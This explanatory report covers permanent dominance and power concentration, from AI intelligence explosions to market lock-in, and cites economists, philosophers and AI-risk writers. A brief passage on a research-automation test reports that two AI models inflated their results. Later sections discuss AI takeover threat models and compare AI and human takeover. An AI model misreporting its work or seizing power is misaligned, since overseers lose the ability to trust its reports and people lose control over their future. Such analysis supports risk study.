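# Winner-take-all outcomes and the risk of permanent dominance: whether power can stay dispersed while competition continues

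## What it means for one actor to win for good

Permanent dominance is a condition in which one actor, such as a firm, a government, a political faction or an AI system, holds so much power that nobody can challenge it again. Economists and scholars of international relations study milder forms of dominance, monopoly and hegemony. These usually end, for example when a new product displaces the old one or a rival state grows richer. Recent writing on artificial intelligence has paid particular attention to permanent dominance because very capable AI could give one actor a self-reinforcing lead and could also remove several of the ordinary ways in which rulers fall.

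Power is already very uneven, but the world is a long way from permanent dominance by one actor. According to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1% of it. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, but almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. The three richest men have around $1 trillion between them.

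### Power and the contests for it

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship will get his way even when others resist. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, adapt this to mean an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including when others resist. Under both definitions, power comes in degrees and an actor has it in relation to others. The second definition is slightly broader, since it also covers an actor that gets its way because nobody notices or because it has persuaded everyone beforehand.

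Power is concentrated when one actor or a small group can get the outcomes it wants even if nearly everyone else resists. "Power concentration" describes how power is distributed at a given moment, not how the actor or group gained it or how long they will keep it.

Competitive dynamics are the continuing rivalry of firms, parties, states or AI systems for customers, office, resources or security. As long as the rivalry is real, the leading position is contestable, meaning others have a real chance of taking it by permitted means. Some of these contests are winner-take-all, where a small difference in performance gives one contestant all or nearly all of the prize. In a presidential election, for example, a candidate who is half a percentage point ahead gets the whole office, but the loser can stand again in the next election. Winner-take-all describes how a contest divides its prize, so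 a society can run such contests for centuries without anyone winning for good.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, uses "winner-take-all" more loosely, for advantages that compound over time. That is a claim about the next round of competition as well as the present one, and it needs separate evidence. A decisive victory, as the term is used here, ends the contest, so that neither the losers nor any newcomer can displace the winner.

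A monopoly is a market with a single seller, or with one so large that the others barely constrain its prices. A firm can reach that position by winning a winner-take-all contest, buying its competitors, or getting an exclusive licence from the state. The monopoly gives the firm power only over the market for its product. A monopoly in chips, for example, doesn't itself give a firm any say over who wins elections, and the firm still has to obey the courts.

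Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom says such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so could a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach.

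The philosopher's later term, decisive strategic advantage, means a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. People often run the two together, but one is a means and the other a world order. An actor could have the advantage and decline to use it. Conversely, states could form a singleton by treaty although none of them was strong enough to conquer the rest. (A decisive *economic* advantage, a lead in growth that a follower's feasible policies cannot undo, is a separate idea again, and a later section takes it up.)

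Lock-in is a state in which some feature of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. The feature may be a ruler, a set of values, or something as harmless as the order of letters on a keyboard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a global government, with no competing states and with AI to help it entrench itself, might keep the same constitution for an extremely long time. The paper also raises the possibility that advanced AI will let people make commitments that bind them indefinitely, unlike today's treaties and constitutions, which later generations can abandon.

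### From a temporary lead to permanent dominance

These terms make more sense as points along a scale. The stages differ in how the leading actor could still lose its place.

| Stage | What the leader has | How it could still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | Better results than its rivals for now | Rivals catch up |
| Market dominance | Most of one market | A substitute, a new entrant or a regulator |
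| Hegemony | Enough wealth and force to set terms for others who remain independent | Others outgrow it or combine against it |
| Decisive victory | A position that no loser or newcomer can take | Death, internal quarrels, decay or a change of heart |
| Permanent dominance | The same position, with a way to survive all of these | No foreseeable way |

Most leads are temporary. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sees the leading American AI companies as often only a few months apart, and American models as generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Such gaps close partly through diffusion, the spread of a technology from its developers to others by trade, imitation, hiring or theft.

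A firm with 90% of a market has only market dominance. TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, according to Stead and Hobbs, but its customers can finance a competitor and its government can regulate it. A dictator who has crushed every opponent at home has won a decisive victory within his country, but the contest may reopen when he dies. A democratic world government could be permanently dominant as an institution, while any party that governs within it has only a temporary lead that it could lose at the next election. An AI system that gains control of all armed force has won decisively, but whether its dominance is permanent depends on whether it can maintain and supply itself without human help and keep its goals unchanged.

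Power can be concentrated without being permanent, as with the dictator, who has nearly all the power in his country but cannot keep it. A political order can also last without a permanent ruler. The world republic's constitution may last for ages, but nobody in particular holds the power, because the voters keep moving it around. Bostrom describes an even clearer case, in which a single moral code spreads across the world because its followers give each other preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted the code, holdouts do better by joining. If monitoring and enforcement work well, the code can then coordinate a whole society without anyone in charge.

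People can also lose power permanently without anybody trying to win it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent human disempowerment as humanity's lasting loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, with no realistic way to restore it. They think this could happen gradually, even amid material prosperity, as institutions hand more decisions to AI systems and come to depend on them. They don't count delegation alone as disempowerment, because people might keep the right to overrule the systems and the practical means to replace them.

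Some remedies limit how long an actor can hold power, and others limit how much power it holds. A term limit stops one person from keeping an office without reducing the office's power. Breaking up a large firm disperses power now, but doesn't by itself stop one of the pieces from growing as large as the original.

### Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment

Stead and Hobbs use "extreme AI-driven power concentration" only for cases that meet three conditions. AI must enable a single actor or a small group to acquire great economic, political or military power, or great power over what people know and believe. That actor or group must use the power to severely disempower a majority of people. The disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

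An actor might acquire the power through better access to AI models. One country or laboratory could gradually add to its lead, or somebody could gain access suddenly by hacking the systems or seizing control of them by force. An actor might also acquire the power by controlling hardware. NVIDIA's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Equal access would not remove the risk, because some actors can do more with the same tools. A government can use AI with a police force, which no private citizen has, and a developer might sell its systems to everyone and still capture almost all of the economic gain.

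Disempowerment also takes several forms in this framework. One is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes a state by relying on AI for work that once needed many human supporters. Another is the slower decay of democratic institutions. AI could also displace labour on a large scale, so that income goes to whoever owns the systems. Stead and Hobbs add coercion by automated surveillance and military force, and control over the flow of information.

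Treating the possession of power and its harmful use as separate steps is convenient for analysis but open to dispute. People who keep their rights only because a ruler allows it have arguably lost their power already, however kindly the ruler behaves. This matters when deciding what to prevent, because anyone who waits for visible harm may find that they have already lost the means to resist it.

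Under the definition, an actor reaches the end of the scale by becoming entrenched. Heads of state have always depended on generals and senior officials, who could turn against them, and on populations whose labour and military service they needed. Stead and Hobbs suggest that AI might weaken both kinds of dependence. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could put the actor beyond the reach of foreign rivals, and values built into AI systems could outlive the people who chose them. Society might also come to rely on the systems so heavily that it could not switch them off. These are possibilities without assigned probabilities, and a later section examines the technical case for them. The middle condition, disempowering the majority, excludes the democratic world government from the definition as long as its elections work, even if it acquires supreme power and entrenches itself.

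### How AI could turn a lead into something larger

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can do, including AI research. A developer with an AGI could therefore use many copies of it to design a better successor, which would do the research faster or better and help design the next system. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this loop is running.

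Suppose two developers are on the same path, six months apart, and each one's research doubles in speed once its own systems reach a certain level. The leader reaches that level first, and in the six months before the follower does, it makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. The follower still trails by six months after that, but the leader's systems are twice as far ahead in ability as they were at the start. The gap in months would also widen if the follower got a smaller boost, say because it had fewer chips to run its systems on. If both sped up on the same day, the gap in ability would stay the same, and the follower would soon trail by only three months. Whether an intelligence explosion produces a lasting winner therefore depends on the starting distance and on when and by how much each developer speeds up. 80,000 Hours notes that competitors might begin intelligence explosions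 of their own, and that one company could entrench its advantage if its rivals started far enough behind or if its first jump in ability was big enough. The explosion might also lose speed soon and let the laggards catch up.

AI already speeds up AI research. The most detailed outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR, an independent research group, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its main estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though human researchers still run the process. Outsiders can check little of these findings because Anthropic redacted more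 than half of the evidence METR found most informative.

AI did much less well in a test of whether it can do such research alone. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave two recent models 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips each and asked them to invent a new training technique. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had published and the models had never seen. The better model achieved at most 15% of the human technique's gains after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Both models also reported inflated results. The test covered only one innovation and two models, so it is weak evidence for a forecast, and Owen and Bye stress how fast progress has been. But an intelligence explosion in the full sense needs AI that can make discoveries with little human help, and this test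 comes closer to measuring that than a speed-up in a laboratory full of people does.

### Three answers

The rest of this report is about whether power can stay dispersed while competition continues, or whether competition among very capable actors eventually produces a winner nobody can remove.

One answer is to replace competition with a central authority, or "singleton", because some dangers come from rivalry itself. Bostrom argues that a singleton could avoid arms races that independent powers might be unable to stop, and that one created before a new technology arrives could share its benefits more fairly than whoever happened to develop it first. But he also warns that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it.

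Another answer is to rely on rivalry to correct itself. A state that adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its neighbours, lose people to them, and eventually copy what they do better. 80,000 Hours adds that most people who are powerful today would lose out if a single actor won, and will try hard to prevent it if they can tell what is going on. This may not work if the leader can pull ahead faster than the others can react.

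The remaining answer is to keep the rivalry but limit how much more the winner ends up with than the loser. Constitutions do this for elections when they let the losing party keep its rights and set a date for the next vote. For AI, 80,000 Hours suggests sharing access to the best systems widely where that is safe, and building data centres in more democracies so that more actors can run those systems. Somebody has to enforce such limits, however. Stronger government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power, but could make it easier for the officials in charge of it to do so.

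## Why a decisive victory may be worse than other outcomes

All three answers assume that a permanent winner is worth preventing. Most people would agree without an argument. 80,000 Hours gives that intuition a fair amount of weight and calls the more specific arguments brittle. But the intuition can't tell anyone how much to give up in order to avoid a winner, so it helps to spell the argument out:

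1. Nobody can remove a victor who has no rivals.
2. Rulers whom nobody can remove do grave harm, or make mistakes that nobody corrects.
3. Contests for total power favour the people who most want it.
4. Under a single set of values, people stop learning from moral disagreement and stop striking bargains between different values.
5. The harm lasts as long as the victor does.

By definition, nobody can remove the victor after a decisive victory. A later section covers how a victor could also outlast old age, quarrels and decay. The other steps in the argument need defending, and permanence alone adds less to it than one might expect.

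### Permanence and the share of bad rule

Suppose each new ruler has a 20% chance of being bad, whatever the last one was like. If a new ruler takes over every term, bad rulers will hold about 20 of the first hundred terms. If the first ruler stays permanently, there is a 20% chance that all hundred terms are bad and an 80% chance that none are. The average number of bad terms is 20 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 4 terms with turnover and 40 without it.

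A risk-averse person will prefer the narrower spread of outcomes, but someone who just adds up periods of good and bad rule will be indifferent, because a good ruler could also last forever.

Now suppose voters remove bad rulers after one term and keep good ones for three. Of every ten rulers, the two bad ones serve two terms in total and the eight good ones serve 24, so bad rule takes up 2 of 26 terms, or about 8%. The permanent ruler still has a 20% chance of being bad. The improvement comes entirely from bad rulers being removed sooner than good ones. If bad rulers instead stayed for three terms and good ones left after one, bad rule would take up 6 of 14 terms, or about 43%, and a permanent ruler picked at random would be the better choice.

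The worst dictators could easily outlast milder ones, since those most willing to shoot protesters may be the hardest to overthrow. The economist Ludwig von Mises thought that dictators had to follow public opinion or fall, so a dictatorship and a democracy with the same public would have the same policies. Caplan (2008), in *Mises' democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, argues that Mises seriously overestimated how well revolution disciplines dictators. If that's right, having many rulers helps little unless procedures such as elections make bad rulers more likely than good ones to lose office.

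Learning can have the same effect. Suppose every ruler serves one term and people improve their institutions after each one, so that the chance of a bad ruler falls by a tenth every time, from 20% to 18% to 16.2% and so on. Over twenty terms, the average chance is just under 9%. A permanent ruler might learn too, but only if he wants to and somebody dares to tell him what went wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that humanity has to prevent existential catastrophes because it can't learn from a failure it never recovers from. It counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove among these catastrophes.

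### What unchecked rulers do

The economist Bryan Caplan has made the best-known case that a government that cannot be removed could be among the worst things to happen to humanity. According to Caplan's *The totalitarian threat* (2008), brutal governments, including those of Russia, Germany and China, killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. Caplan says that these governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power and used the rest mainly to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers.

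A ruler who was certain to keep power might still repress people. 80,000 Hours considers the hopeful argument that such a ruler would have no rational reason to censor critics or torture dissidents, since autocrats repress people partly because they fear losing power. But on Caplan's account, fear explains only the smaller part of what totalitarian governments did, and a secure ruler who wanted to remake human beings would have more freedom to try. 80,000 Hours adds that spite and fanaticism would remain, and cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what a small group with unchecked power can do.

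This evidence is limited because these are the worst governments of a violent century, and plenty of autocrats have done much less harm. These governments also all had foreign enemies, so none shows how a ruler without any rivals would behave.

Rulers also make mistakes without meaning any harm. Bayesian Investor's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Caplan's chapter, picks out his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with the ones they take seriously. This is plausible, because frightened officials hide bad news, but a ruler who finally believes it can order everyone to act. A victor who governs the whole world also loses the chance to compare how different countries' policies turn out. Caplan remarks that countries that "did nothing" about poverty in the twentieth century frequently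 became rich through gradual growth, while countries that waged total war on it frequently choked off growth and starved. Whether or not this sweeping summary is right, people can only argue about it because different countries tried different policies.

Caplan also argues that foreign rivals make succession harder for a totalitarian regime, which can last only if it hands power to people who still believe in it. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2005), an economics website, he says that a regime sharing the world with freer countries must either expose its future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously far behind. He concludes that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government.

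Caplan (Econlib, 2008) gives a 5% probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that's about one chance in 20,000 each year that such a government appears. He calls the figure a guess, and he made it well before today's AI systems existed. He also says that anyone who fears for their own future after reading his chapter is taking him too seriously. The outcome could still be important despite the low annual risk, because the harm could last for many generations.

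### Who wins a contest for total power

So far we have assumed that the permanent ruler has the same 0.2 chance of being bad as everybody else, which is probably too low. 80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power are quite likely to have other bad traits, and this can raise the chance of a bad ruler a lot even if few people are ruthless.

Suppose 1,000 people are in a position to seize total power, and 5% of them are ruthless. If half of the ruthless and 2% of the rest try, 25 ruthless people and 19 others make the attempt. The ruthless are then 57% of those who try, compared with 5% of those who could have. If ruthlessness also helps them win, their share among victors is higher still. These figures are invented, but they show why the average person's character is a poor guide to the winner's.

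The strength of this filter depends on how the contest works. It is severe for a general who plots a coup and weaker for an engineer whose company happens to be ahead when AI research speeds up, though the engineer still has to decide to use the lead against everyone else. The selection may also favour some good qualities. 80,000 Hours suggests that winners might be unusually competent, or might take power reluctantly because others were racing to build unsafe AI and concentration seemed the lesser evil. It doesn't find this argument especially persuasive, and a ruthless person would also claim to have taken power reluctantly.

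Ordinary elections attract ambitious people too, but a politician who expects to leave office has less to gain from cheating than one who could keep it forever. Because people will risk more for a bigger prize, making victory permanent may change who enters the contest and what they are willing to do. If this makes a bad winner more likely, permanence raises the expected share of time under bad rule.

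### One set of values

A victor could be sane, honest and well-meaning, and still be wrong about what matters. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. When power is dispersed, there's a good chance that some influential people will question the values they grew up with, and their disagreements may prompt others to do the same.

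The philosopher William MacAskill has developed a broader version of this worry with Fin Moorhouse. They start from a claim they call "no easy eutopia": only a narrow range of likely futures capture most of the value that humanity could achieve. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) discusses one reason, which is that the value of a future may be the product of several factors instead of their sum. If so, a civilisation that scores full marks on four factors and one tenth on the fifth achieves only a tenth of the possible value. A ruler who got most things right but had one serious blind spot could then lose nearly all of that value.

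In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay in the same series, Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people can be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them. The question is whether people in future would aim at the good in a similar way.

Forethought's essay summary *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* casts doubt on whether everyone would come to agree on the right values. If moral anti-realism is true, meaning that there are no moral facts independent of what people value, people could reflect carefully and still reach different conclusions. The summary gives the example of hedonistic utilitarians, who agree that only pleasure and suffering matter but still have to settle which kind of experience is best. This weakens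 the hope that a free society will find the right values given enough time. It also makes trusting one victor's values a worse idea, because even a thoughtful victor may not reach the conclusions that other thoughtful people would.

Compromise looks more promising than a decisive victory. Suppose one group wants the Earth's wildernesses left alone, and another wants as many flourishing lives as possible and doesn't mind where. If each controls half of the world's resources, they can agree to keep the Earth wild and build settlements in space. Each might get 90% of what it wants. If instead one group takes everything, and each has an equal chance of winning, each gets 50% on average.

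This gain depends on the two groups' values being compatible. If each group wants to fill all available space with its own favourite thing, dividing the space gives each of them half, the same as the average from a winner-take-all lottery. Having more people in power doesn't automatically help either. Suppose 10% of people hold the correct moral view. A randomly chosen victor has a 10% chance of holding it. Among twenty independent power-holders, there's an 88% chance that at least one holds it, but each controls only a twentieth of the resources. Without trade, the correct view governs 10% of the resources on average in both cases. Like turnover among rulers, dispersal improves the average only with some further mechanism, which here is bargaining.

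Moorhouse and MacAskill think that a minority motivated by the good could bargain for highly valuable outcomes, but that threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains. For example, a group might threaten to create something others find horrific unless they meet its demands. No one is left to threaten a sole victor, which is a point in favour of having one. Whether dispersed power is better in this respect depends on whether people can enforce rules against extortion.

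### Subjection to a kind master

The arguments above are about what a victor might do. The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object even if the victor never does anything harmful. In *Republicanism* (1997), he says that one person dominates another by being able to interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. In later work he describes domination as power that the people subject to it don't control.

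Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master never beats him and lets him live more or less as he likes. Pettit thinks this slave is not free, though he would seem free if freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you. He is not free because he can act only with his master's permission. He has to watch the master's moods and be careful what he says. Good treatment doesn't remove the wrong, because the wrong lies in the relationship.

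A permanent victor would put nearly everyone in that position, with no other master to run away to. That is why Pettit's argument fits power concentration so well and doesn't need to assume that the victor would be cruel or make mistakes. The argument doesn't condemn all authority, because a law can interfere with people without dominating them if they control the government that makes it.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view of freedom as non-interference, reply that it can explain what is wrong with having a master. Masters often do interfere, and the likelihood of interference reduces the slave's freedom. Carter and Kramer see much less wrong when the master is certain to stay kind. An AI ruler with fixed, benevolent goals would be a clear test, because it would have the means to control everyone but would never misuse them. Its subjects might have a great deal of freedom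 on Carter and Kramer's view, but on Pettit's view they would still depend on a will they couldn't control.

Even those who agree with Pettit have to decide how bad domination is compared with other evils. Living under a kind master may be better than a nuclear war. Permanence makes domination last longer and harder to escape, but it doesn't create it, since a ruler who leaves after one term may dominate people during that term.

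### Benevolent victors and democratic world governments

In the worked example with selective removal, bad rulers held power about 8% of the time. A victor who ruled permanently would beat that average if people could be at least 93% sure, before giving him power, that he was good and would remain so. Keeping him in power would then protect people from later bad rulers.

We would need to be confident that the ruler would stay good for a very long time. If a good ruler has only a 0.5% chance of turning bad each term, the chance that he has done so by the hundredth term is about 39%, and nobody could do anything about it. One reason to expect such a change, according to 80,000 Hours, is that rulers whose power is secure have no incentive to keep serving everyone else's interests and face no consequences when they stop. It accepts that a generous ruler in a rich world could give most people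 better material lives than the very richest have today, but they would have no say in whether the generosity continued.

A democratic singleton avoids much of this problem. Voters can remove the governing party, which provides selective removal, and parties can keep bargaining over values in the legislature. Pettit's complaint is also much weaker if voters really control the government.

If a democratic singleton failed, the failure might be permanent. *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. It also argues that world government would worsen voter ignorance and could degenerate into authoritarianism or even totalitarianism. A federation could partly answer the objection about moving, since people could still move between regions with different laws.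 Degeneration would be harder to address, because there would be no foreign democracies to shelter exiles and show citizens an alternative, as there are when a national democracy collapses today. Caplan goes further and suggests that those who want countries to unite against threats to humanity should consider whether unification is the greater threat.

### Lasting harm without a winner

Dispersed power can also cause irreversible harm. 80,000 Hours lists several dangers that a single winner might reduce. A sole AI developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, one dominant country would have no other great power to fight, and fewer people would have access to dangerous technology such as engineered diseases. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry that evolutionary pressures, rather than deliberate choices, might guide the future.

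Suppose we change the worked example so that each term under a bad ruler carries a 5% chance of destroying civilisation. With random turnover, each new ruler has a 20% chance of being bad, so the risk is 1% a term, or about 63% over a hundred terms. A permanent ruler has the same 20% chance of being bad, and destruction is almost certain if he is, so the total risk is about 20%. Selective removal cuts the 63% to about a third, which is still worse than having a permanent ruler. Turnover lets people correct mistakes, but it also gives more bad rulers a turn, and one of them may do something irreversible.

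The comparison favors the permanent ruler because it assumes that a good one never causes a catastrophe and never turns bad. It also leaves out the contest that put him in power. 80,000 Hours says the prospect of someone winning everything could make powerful actors more willing to take risky bets and hostile steps to avoid losing. Still, the example shows that the argument against a decisive victory doesn't justify unlimited rivalry. That argument is strongest when societies can survive their bad rulers, so limiting the damage any one ruler can do is as important as removing him. Bostrom's case for a central authority, which a later section examines, starts from doubts about whether rivals could keep the damage within such limits.

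### A person, a firm, a state or an AI system

How bad a victory would be also depends on what kind of actor wins. A single person has the fewest internal checks. No colleagues can outvote him, so his grudges can become policy. But his dominance may end when he dies.

A firm begins with more checks, because directors can dismiss the chief executive and customers can refuse to pay. Its owners mostly want profit, which gives them little reason to persecute anyone. But customers and staff restrain a firm only while it needs them. 80,000 Hours says AI could replace more and more of an organisation's employees and leave a very small number of people in charge. Victory by such a firm would differ little from victory by a small group of individuals.

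States have courts, ministries, factions and often a procedure for replacing the leader. Reformers can use these to change a state from within, so a state with working institutions may be the least bad human victor. But institutions also make a bad state more dangerous, because they include police, prisons and schools, and states carried out the mass killings in Caplan's argument.

An AI victor might never die, and people know much less about what it would want than what a human would want. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025), a rough research note, compares the two. Davidson observes that the AI systems of the time were patient, honest and cooperative by human standards. Developers had trained them to be this way, whereas evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty in humans. So he expects an average AI system to live up to human moral standards better than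 an average person.

The relevant comparison, though, is between an AI system that seized power and a person who did. If an AI system took over, its training must have failed in at least one important way. Because people are so uncertain about AI values, the systems that take over could also have much worse values than the average system, possibly worse than those of human usurpers. Davidson softens this conclusion by arguing that whether a system seizes power depends mostly on whether it accepts correction and respects other people's rights, and only partly on how good its long-term aims are. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent values.

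Among humans, Davidson expects the filter to select people with "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a manipulative disposition). Humans can also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks is less likely in AI. But some people behave badly only to get ahead, and they might behave better once they had won. He also expects an AI victor to be more competent than a human one and so to avoid extremely damaging mistakes, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

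*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but also describes how this could be wrong. Developers may increasingly train AI systems on automated tasks that reward productivity, with only a small share of the training devoted to being helpful and honest. The resulting drives might lead these systems to use the future for something with almost no value to humans. One commenter on the LessWrong copy said that several people had considered the question before and concluded that a human takeover was probably better in expectation.

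Much of the disagreement is about what an AI system would care about. Most humans, including many bad ones, value happiness and friendship, so a human victor would probably leave some room for them. An AI victor might leave none, but it would be less likely to hurt people for pleasure. Davidson expects AI systems to pursue goals that humans would recognise and mostly approve of. His ranking would be hard to defend without this expectation, which he bases on the behaviour of AI systems that had no chance of taking over the world.

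### How experts rate the danger

No one can measure how bad a permanent victory would be, but a recent survey covers a related risk, power centralisation. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts rated the severity of only those risks they claimed to know about, and 80 claimed expertise in power centralisation.

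| Measure | Power centralisation | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) | 3.47 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | 18% | 17% |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 with pragmatic, cost-effective measures | 11% | 7% |

Power centralisation ranked fourth for severity, just behind three risks that tied at 3.49. When all the experts chose their top three concerns, 23.5% included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

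These numbers cover much more than a permanent winner. The definition the experts saw was AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfairly shared benefits and more inequality. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so an expert could have given a high probability while thinking only of financial losses. The scale put "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level, though Saeri and colleagues admit that it might belong at a higher one, alongside a far larger death toll. The experts may also be more worried than most, since people who volunteer for such surveys often are, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

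The experts regarded rivalry and concentration as about equally severe, so the survey gives little support for accepting one to end the other. They also expected ordinary precautions to do less about concentration than about rivalry, although the estimates are very uncertain. One expert's explanation was that the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position further.

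## When market leads grow and when they fade

Economists have spent decades trying to explain why some companies' leads grow until no competitor remains while others vanish when a new product appears.

### What makes a lead grow

Suppose two companies sell accounting software, and one has 10 million customers while the other has 1 million. Each spends $100 million writing its program, however many copies it sells, so the leader has to recover $10 from each customer and the follower $100. At a price of $50, the leader makes a large profit and the follower goes out of business. This is an economy of scale, which means that the cost per unit falls as output rises.

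The leader may also benefit from a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Accountants learn the accounting program most of their clients have, and new clients buy the one most accountants know. Switching costs then help the leader keep the customers it has won. If moving records and retraining staff costs a customer $50, a rival program has to be more than $50 cheaper or better to be worth switching to. Switching costs protect a company less in a fast-growing market, where most buyers are new.

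Learning by doing means that a producer gets better with experience. Suppose a chip maker's cost per chip falls by 20% each time it doubles the total number of chips it has ever made. A company that has made eight times as many chips as its rival has doubled its total three more times, so its cost per chip is about half as high. Even if the rival built enough factories to match the leader's yearly output, it would still lack the experience unless it hired the leader's engineers.

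These advantages can fade. If the software leader grows from 10 million to 20 million customers, it saves another $5 per customer, but the follower saves $50 per customer by growing from 1 million to 2 million. A small rival that survives long enough can therefore remove most of its disadvantage without matching the leader's sales.

### Chance and lock-in

Feedback of this kind can turn an accident into a lasting outcome. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, analysed a market where people choose between two new technologies, A and B, each of which improves as more people adopt it. The adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and each keeps whatever he chooses. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. With some illustrative numbers, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of people who have already adopted A and B, the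 benefits are:

| | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | 10 + 0.1*a* | 7 + 0.1*b* |
| People who prefer B | 7 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first everyone follows their own preference, so each arrival raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal odds. Once A is more than 30 adopters ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A and its lead only grows. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 30 ahead. On average, one of them gets that far ahead after about 960 adoptions. If each adoption added 0.2 to the benefit instead of 0.1, a lead of more than 15 would be enough, and reaching it would take about 260 adoptions on average.

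The better technology can lose. If the people who prefer B get 9 from A at the start instead of 7, they hardly mind which they use, while the others still strongly prefer A. A is then the better choice for the population as a whole. A needs a lead of only 11 to win and B needs a lead of 31, but B still wins 26% of the time.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which uses an earlier version of the model, compares technologies that improve as more people adopt them with technologies that get worse. Hydroelectric power gets worse, because builders use the best dam sites first. People then switch to whichever technology is behind, and the two share the market. They can also share it if the benefits of experience run out before either gets far enough ahead. After a lock-in, a small subsidy to the losing technology has no effect, and a large one may only shift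 the whole market to that technology.

Nobody owns the technologies in Arthur's model, so nobody can cut prices or pay people to adopt one. Lock-in to a technology also differs from dominance by a company. Nearly every keyboard in the English-speaking world has the QWERTY layout, but the layout gives no manufacturer power over the others.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of the idea of lock-in, accept that early choices often have lasting effects and that people sometimes regret a choice for reasons they couldn't have foreseen. They doubt that markets often leave people with a product they know, or could have known, to be worse when a feasible switch would pay for itself, because anyone who saw such an opportunity could make money from it.

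They use a numerical example of Arthur's to show how. The first adopter gets 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B overtakes A after 30 adoptions. Suppose A gains 0.1 with each adoption and B gains 0.3. If people look only at their own immediate benefit, they will all choose A. But if a company owned B, it could pay the first adopter 6 to make up the difference, the second 5.7, and so on. After 20 people it would have spent 63 and could stop paying, since B would then match the 10 that A offers its first adopter. With 100 adopters, B produces 390 more in total benefits than A, so the owner could recover its 63 from that gain. A's owner could pay people too, but it would have less to gain.

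The history of the video recorder fits this account fairly well. Sony began selling Betamax machines in 1975, with tapes that lasted an hour. In the summer of 1977 RCA brought out a machine using the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax in America. Buyers wanted longer tapes, and Sony's two-year head start didn't keep it in the lead. By 1983 Betamax had only 12% of the world market. Liebowitz and Margolis also reject the usual story about QWERTY, in which typists are stuck with a layout much slower than the one August Dvorak invented in 1932.

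Other cases are harder to settle. Arthur suggests that petrol cars beat steam cars partly because a few petrol designs were temporarily better in the late 1890s, and that steam might have been as good with as much development. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that nobody can refute a similar claim about electric cars, because nobody knows what engineers would have discovered if they had spent a century developing them.

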